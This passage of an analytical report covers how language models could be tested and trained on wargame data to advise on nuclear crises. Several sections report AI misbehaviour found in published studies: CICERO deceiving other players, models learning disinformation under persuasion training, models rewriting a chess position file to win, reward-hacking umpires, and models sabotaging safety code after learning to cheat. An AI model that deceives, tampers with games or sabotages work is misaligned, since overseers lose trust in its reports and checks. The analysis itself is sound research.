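Another method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed it in 2021. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question without contact, and each person's reward is larger the closer their answer is to the other group's median. Because the groups can't coordinate, the obvious strategy is to give the answer a careful person would reach from the evidence and hope the other group does the same. In an experiment on questions whose answers could be checked, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded directly for accuracy.

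To test a model, the tester would ask a panel of experts for the chance that a blockade leads to nuclear threats, keep their answers secret, and score the model on how closely it predicts their median estimate. This detects a model that doesn't know what informed people think or can't express it as a reasonable probability. Unlike a right-or-wrong answer key, this method can also score probability estimates.

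A model's score depends on which panel it is compared with. In the 2022 tournament, the median nuclear expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 8%. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, put it at about 4%. An estimate of 4% from a model would match the superforecasters' median but be half the experts' median.

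A poor adviser can do well under reciprocal scoring by predicting what experts believe, even when the experts are wrong. A model trained on the experts' articles has a large advantage at this. Using models as the panel makes the problem worse. Reciprocal scoring relies on the truth being the easiest answer for independent forecasters to agree on, but two copies of one model could score perfectly by both answering 50% to every question. Even models from different companies were trained on much of the same text.

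Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy developed a related method that can overrule a majority. Each panel member gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it, and the method selects the answer that turns out more popular than predicted. If 40% of a panel say that a blockade would fail, but members predicted on average that only 25% would say so, the method selects "fail". The rationale is that people who know something unusual tend to realise that others don't know it. When the researchers tested the method in 2017 on questions with known answers, it made about a fifth fewer errors than a simple majority vote. But it can only find knowledge that somebody on the panel has, and it is quite possible that no panel member knows how a nuclear exchange would unfold.

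### Testing the tests with bad advisers

A tester can find out how much these methods miss by building bad advisers on purpose. For example, the tester could instruct a copy of a model to assume, without saying so, that a nuclear threat always makes the other side back down, and then run the copy through every test.

Comparison with the expert key would probably expose this copy's error, since most experts would reject some of the threats the copy recommends. Consistency checks might well miss it, because a false assumption about threats can be consistent with all the model's other answers. Short-range forecasts would reveal it only if enough governments made nuclear threats during the test. Reciprocal scoring would miss it if the copy could still predict what experts believe and the false assumption affected only its advice.

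Twenty such copies, each with a different fault, would show which faults the tests can detect and how severe they must be. The tester should mix them with unaltered copies and have someone else grade them all, so that the grader doesn't go looking for errors. However, people can only plant faults that they recognise as faults. If the experts and the tester believe that a blockade is a safe way to apply pressure, and the model's advice reflects the same assumption, nobody will think to plant that belief as a fault, and the model will pass.

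## Training a model on wargame data

A model trained on experts' games can also learn the mistakes those experts share. Developers can train a model on wargame data by having it imitate recorded players, rewarding it for good outcomes in a game, or adding game records and scenarios to its training text.

### What each kind of training teaches

To train by imitation, a developer shows the model each recorded situation *s* and the action *a* that the players took, then adjusts the model to make those actions more likely. If π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives to action *a* in situation *s*, training maximises this sum over all the recorded decisions:

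Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

With enough data, the model gets the highest total by choosing each action as often as the players did, regardless of whether the action worked. Players' biases affect *a*, so the model copies them too.

In reinforcement learning, the model picks its own actions and receives a reward for the result. Training maximises the average reward:

E[*R*(*o*)], where *a* ~ π(· | *s*) and *o* ~ *U*(· | *s*, *a*)

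The symbol ~ means "drawn from". *U* is the umpire, or the software, that decides which outcome *o* follows from an action, and *R* is the designer's score for that outcome. The umpire's beliefs therefore affect the outcomes, and the designer's priorities affect the scores. Players' biases matter less here, unless the opponent is a model that imitates players.

Developers often combine the two. They start with a model π₀ that has learned from examples, and subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from it. The best policy is then:

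π(*a* | *s*) ∝ π₀(*a* | *s*) × exp(*r*(*a*) / β)

Here *r*(*a*) is the average reward for action *a* under the umpire's rulings. Suppose that a model trained on players' decisions recommends a blockade 30% of the time and recommends talks the other 70%. Success earns one point, β is 0.1, and the umpire gives talks a 50% chance of success. If the umpire gives the blockade a 60% chance, the model recommends it 54% of the time after training on the rulings. If the umpire gives the blockade a 40% chance, the model recommends it 14% of the time. Without the penalty, the model would always recommend the blockade in the first case and never in the second. This difference comes entirely from the umpire's opinion, since a real blockade would be equally likely to succeed in both cases.

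The third method adds wargame material to the ordinary training text, so the model learns to predict every word of it, including the briefing, the players' arguments and the umpire's report. The model may learn useful facts about how officials work, but it also learns whatever else the documents assert. In 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch with extra documents about how AI systems behave. Documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Accounts of how leaders behave in a crisis might similarly influence a model's choices, though League and Dawson consider the source of escalation in AI wargames an open question.

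### Ninety-six decisions

The US-China game by Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams that each made two moves, so it produced 96 decision records. The game had eight combinations of treatments, which leaves about twelve records from six teams for each combination. A team's second move is also not independent of its first.

A developer also has to keep some teams out of training to test the model. Setting aside ten teams leaves 76 records for training. If the model correctly predicts the main choice of six of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 26% to 88%.

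Large models can change their behaviour after very few examples. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a 65-billion-parameter model into a capable assistant using 1,000 carefully chosen examples, but the model mostly learned how to present knowledge it already had. A model might similarly learn from 96 records to write like an American deputy secretary, but it can't learn from them how decisions differ between crises, because they all come from the same crisis.

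Other published games help a little. The International Crisis Wargame adds 212 response plans from its two scenarios. SIGNAL's 425 games contain up to 6,375 player-rounds, but the players were competing for points.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed using SIGNAL to learn models of conflict, which could be much simpler than a language model. They sorted each round of 44 board games into one of about a dozen classes, such as peace, conventional threat and nuclear exchange. An analyst can then estimate how often one class follows another. If every game ran for five rounds, the data would contain 176 transitions between rounds. Twelve classes allow 144 different transitions, so many would appear once or never, and even this simple model needs more games to estimate them reliably.

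### What an audit found in the Pentagon's archives

The US military plays far more wargames than researchers publish, so its archives are an obvious place to look for data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined access to these archives in *Defense Analysis* (2023).

The defence department had created a central repository after a 2015 order, but most organisations did not have to upload their games. Some officials avoided it because it was hard to navigate, lacked consistent reporting standards and couldn't hold anything classified above secret. Several wargaming officials had never heard of it, and others thought it had closed. The Army, the Navy and the agency that runs spy satellites kept their own systems, with no regular way of sharing data. GAO found that some results were never recorded, and that officials who wanted to combine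 games about the same scenario or adversary could not do so effectively.

The number of entries also overstates how much a developer could use. According to a Modern War Institute article about the Joint Staff's wargaming programmes, there were over 750 entries for past and future games but only a little over 100 full reports. A report may describe a game's design and conclusions without recording what each team decided.

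A model would learn the wrong lessons from some wargame records. Officials told GAO about an aerospace contractor that ran a game and may have used it to promote systems it sold. In another game, a research centre knew too little about certain underwater capabilities to adjudicate the players' moves properly. If nobody marks these problems in the files, a model will learn from such games as readily as from sound ones.

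GAO recommended common standards for reporting and sharing wargame data. The department agreed and paid for a study, but as of December 2025 it had given GAO no update. Better standards would mostly help with future games, since discussions that went unrecorded in past games can't be recovered. Secrecy would remain a problem, because a model trained on secret records might repeat them. The department would probably have to classify the model, so few outsiders could test it.

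### Filling the gap with model-generated games

Models can produce decisions much faster than people. Payne's 21 games between models contain about 650 choices, nearly seven times as many as the 48 human teams made. In CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Dan Tadross propose training models on curated data to play officials and adversaries who are too busy to take part or too hard to recruit. Tadross works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in this kind of work.

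All wargames have been described as "a form of synthetic data", because even the best scenario only approximates reality. The scenario is always synthetic, but the decisions are synthetic only when a model makes them instead of a person.

Suppose a developer trains a model on the 96 records and has it generate 10,000 new games. Those games reflect what the model learned from the records and from its earlier training. If none of the 48 teams proposed secret talks, the new games can't show how often officials would propose them.

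Human checks on generated data are often limited. GPT-5.1 wrote 1,816 scenarios for the benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, and 1,535 remained after it graded them. Two people checked 30 of these, or about 2%, to see whether they could recognise the intended type of game. This was a sensible check of the scenarios' structure, but it offers little evidence on whether real governments would face such choices.

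Generated data can also pass on traits that nobody can see in it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally did not appear when the two models had different starting points. Training a model on its own crisis games might therefore strengthen a tendency that no reader of the transcripts would notice.

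Generated games are still useful for testing software, finding gaps in the rules and giving human players a readily available opponent. They can also teach a model something new if a reliable outside check determines what worked, as the rules do in Go.

### CICERO, tested in the game it learned

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, representing European powers before the First World War, negotiate in private and then all move at once. In 2022 Meta published CICERO, an AI that plays it. Meta trained CICERO on about 125,000 games from a Diplomacy website, about 40,000 of which included messages. CICERO learned from these records how people write and move. It then planned its moves to get a good result, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play.

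Meta had good reason to use human games. An earlier program from its researchers, DORA, learned only by playing against itself, so it had no way to learn the conventions that people follow. It was excellent at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full game its style was incompatible with that of agents trained on human play.

CICERO played 40 games in an online league. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) report in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. They ran two dozen more games with people, and CICERO won nearly all of them. But the human players could reliably identify it as the AI, and it was less persuasive than they were.

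Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of CICERO to see how much its messages contributed. Some copies could send messages and the rest could not. The best kind of message gained a copy only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide who wins) than random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 more. These games don't show how much CICERO's messages helped against people, but they give reason not to treat victories as proof of negotiating skill.

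*AI Deception* (2023) notes that Meta trained CICERO on a "truthful" subset of the data, yet as France it still conspired with Germany to trick England. CICERO wrote its messages to fit its current plan, but it could later drop that plan if another looked better. Similarly, a crisis adviser trained only on careful, measured memos could argue for a reckless plan in the same tone.

Developers of Diplomacy programs can also select good players. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) used 4,000 games that the website's administrator had chosen based partly on the players' ratings and past wins. Crisis games have no comparable record of who decides well, so developers have to rely on rank and job titles.

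Meta tested CICERO in Diplomacy, the game it had learned, with the same map, rules and scoring. CICERO faced new opponents, but its victories didn't depend on whether the game resembles real diplomacy.

### From a simulated dogfight to a real aircraft

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs flew simulated F-16s. Heron Systems, a small company, trained the winning program with reinforcement learning, and it beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulation gave the program unrealistic advantages. The program always knew its opponent's exact position and made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training flights.

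DARPA then moved its work to the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, reported some differences between the flights and the simulations. Engineers could compare the simulator's predicted turn with the aircraft's actual turn, change the software and fly again. Over 21 flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. By September 2023 an AI was flying the X-62A in practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16.

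Each flight gave the engineers an outcome that no umpire had chosen, but corrected only part of the simulation. Nobody fired a weapon, and the human pilot followed training rules, so the flights are weak evidence of how an enemy would fight for survival.

Nobody can run the equivalent of these test flights for a nuclear crisis. Suppose an umpire assumes that mobilising troops makes the other side back down 70% of the time. Even if similar crises happened often, analysts would need about 80 of them to estimate the true rate to within ten percentage points. They would also have to separate the effect of mobilising from leaders' reasons for it.

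The true rate could also change. If a rival learns that an AI adviser recommends mobilisation as a routine signal, the rival may stop taking mobilisations seriously.

### Exploiting the umpire

Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earns reward, including behaviour that exploits mistakes in the rulings. If an AI umpire nearly always approves plans that mention close coordination with allies, a model might learn to mention it in every plan, whether or not the allies have agreed to anything.

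Batu El and James Zou showed a similar effect in 2025. They trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, all played by another language model. They hadn't asked for deception, but the training increased it. In the simulated elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. In the sales task, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%.

Models can also tamper with the game. The same year, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues asked reasoning models to beat a strong chess program, and some of the models rewrote the file that stored the position so that they were winning.

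A developer can detect this failure by having the model's moves judged by a second umpire whose rulings aren't used in training. If the success rate rises from 55% to 80% with the first umpire but only to 57% with the second, most of the improvement probably comes from exploiting the first umpire. Training with several umpires helps only against errors they don't share.

### Learning that action pays

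Crisis games begin after something has gone wrong, so their records contain few days when the best decision was to do nothing. A model that imitates these records may learn that officials always respond.

Rewards can make this worse. Suppose waiting earns no points, while a show of force has a 40% chance of earning one point and a 10% chance of starting a war. If a war subtracts one point, the average reward for force is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the model learns to use it. If a war subtracts 100 points, the average is 0.4 − 10 = −9.6, and the model learns to wait. What the model learns therefore depends on the penalty the designer chooses, and no record of past nuclear wars can show what that penalty should be.

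No published study appears to have measured this effect after training on crisis games. The nearest evidence comes from questions a model should decline to answer, such as those that leave out necessary information. In 2025 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining. Such training typically rewards correct answers, so it gives a model little reason to decline. Declining to answer is very different from declining to fight, but training may fail to reward either one when it is the right choice.

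Uneventful scenarios can reveal whether a model, like a human player, has learned to act for the sake of acting. A developer can give the model these scenarios before and after training. If it recommends action more often afterwards, it has probably learned this fault.

### Narrow training with wider effects

Training on one task can change how a model behaves on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the examples included a harmless reason for the flawed code, such as a class on security, the effect disappeared.

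Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to cheat on programming tasks could have similar effects. A model that had learned to cheat tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time when asked to work on it. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider effects, though it still cheated.

Nobody knows whether rewarding simulated nuclear strikes would affect a model in this way. A strike in a game isn't malicious, and both experiments suggest that the stated purpose matters, so clearly labelling the training as a game might stop bad habits from spreading. But the label could also stop the model from applying anything useful outside the game.

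Developers should also test the model on ordinary requests, such as giving medical advice, helping with a dispute between neighbours or deleting someone's files, and compare its answers before and after training. Testing only on crisis scenarios would miss changes in how the model behaves elsewhere.

### Test games that leak into training

If a developer splits the 96 records at random, many teams will have one move in the training set and the other in the test set. The model can then use what it learned about a team to predict that team's other decision. Keeping both of a team's moves in the same set prevents this, but every test team still plays the scenario that the model trained on. To test whether the model has learned anything about crises in general, the developer has to hold out whole scenarios.

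Test scenarios can leak into training data in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues released their game's materials, and the Hoover Institution offers scripts for its own, so a model may have been trained on them before the developer adds any wargame data. Games generated by a model can also contain a test scenario if that model had been exposed to it.

In 2025, Shanchao Liang and colleagues found signs of leakage in a well-known programming test. They gave models a description of each bug, but not the code, and asked which file contained the bug. The best result was 76% on projects in the test and 53% on projects outside it. Some of the gap may exist because the projects in the test are famous, but the gap is hard to explain without memory of some kind.

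It would be a warning sign if a crisis model performed much better on an old scenario than on a new one of similar difficulty. The designer could write several scenarios at once, publish some and keep the rest offline until the test. Each unpublished scenario can be used for only one test, because a developer who adjusts the model after seeing the results is then using that scenario for training.

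### What governments are building

On 9 January 2026 the US defence department, now called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy with seven priority projects meant to start in fiscal year 2026 (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Ender's Foundry, aims to speed up AI-enabled simulation, with feedback between simulations, their developers and military operations. The department's announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, also describes Agent Network, which covers AI support for decisions from campaign planning to strikes.

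Feedback from operations could correct a simulation's figures for fuel, repairs or sensor range, much as test flights did for the X-62A, but not its assumptions about a nuclear exchange. The strategy also pushes hard for access to data, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). That might help with the scattered archives GAO described, but won't help with games that left no record.

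Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) describes early versions of two kinds of wargaming tool that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is building. In GenWar, a language model turns a player's plain English into instructions for AFSIM, a military simulation that rejects physically impossible moves. In SAGE, language models can play officials, foreign leaders and the umpire. James Miller of APL said SAGE "loves to go off the rails" when AI plays every part.

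AFSIM can stop a model from making physically impossible moves, but it can't calculate whether Beijing would accept a ceasefire. Training a model on AFSIM's results would therefore correct some of its mistakes using simulated physics, while training it on SAGE's all-AI games would correct it only against another model's output.

Johns Hopkins APL (2025) later brought its tools together in the GenWar Lab. Kevin Mather, who leads the lab, said that it applies commercial language models to its sponsors' problems. The lab therefore mostly uses existing models rather than training new ones on wargame records. It hopes to run hundreds of games in days and look for patterns. If someone later trained a model on those games, the model would learn those patterns.

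The US Air Force also wants AI on both sides of its games. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that it asked companies in November 2025 for systems in which an AI agent represents every entity in a game. A year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said the department did not really know how to include the fog of war, even for American forces. Niewood suggested that AI personas of commanders might help. But building a persona requires evidence of how the commander decides, and that evidence is scarcest for countries like China that have not fought a major war recently.

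The US Marine Corps may produce some new human data. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes an online contest, scheduled for December 2026 to April 2027, between people and an AI from the company Strategy Robot. The AI uses computational game theory to plan battles with drone swarms and carrier groups. If the Marines keep the records, researchers could use them to study how people adapt to an AI opponent over several months. But because the players are competing for prizes in a battle simulation, researchers will learn more about tactics than about decisions to start a war.

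### Whether any model has passed a test outside its games

No published model appears to have learned from records of human crisis games and then passed a convincing test outside those games. Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) come closest to claiming this in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*. They describe one model for planning and another for wargaming, and list 2,847 complete wargame transcripts in their training data. But they give the same number for the historical campaign plans used to train the planning model, so it is unclear how many wargames they had.

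The forecasting results are for the planning model, which Imanov and colleagues report was right about 73% of the time on yes-or-no questions a year ahead, compared with 68% for experts, and 59% of the time five years ahead. A five-year forecast must start from January 2021 or earlier to be scored by January 2026, but their training data run to 2026. Unless they trained a separate version on older text, the training data may have included some of the answers. The results also don't show that learning from wargames improved the model's forecasts.

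A model trained to imitate people can work outside its original setting when it has far more data. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur on over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did, and also did well on some experiments unlike those it was trained on. Wei Liu and Nai Ding later replaced the instructions in some of the tasks, in one test telling Centaur always to answer "J". It often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the data instead of understanding the task.

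Centaur was trained on about 100,000 choices for every record in the US-China game. A crisis model can't match that, but researchers could run a small version of the same test with published games. They could train a model on the US-China game and the International Crisis Wargame, then have it predict what teams chose in Schneider's maritime crisis series, provided the results were not in its earlier training data. To show that the wargame records helped, the model would have to predict better than both the same model without the extra training and a simple guess based on how often players usually escalate. Success would show that training on two games improves predictions about a third, but not that it improves predictions about real crises.
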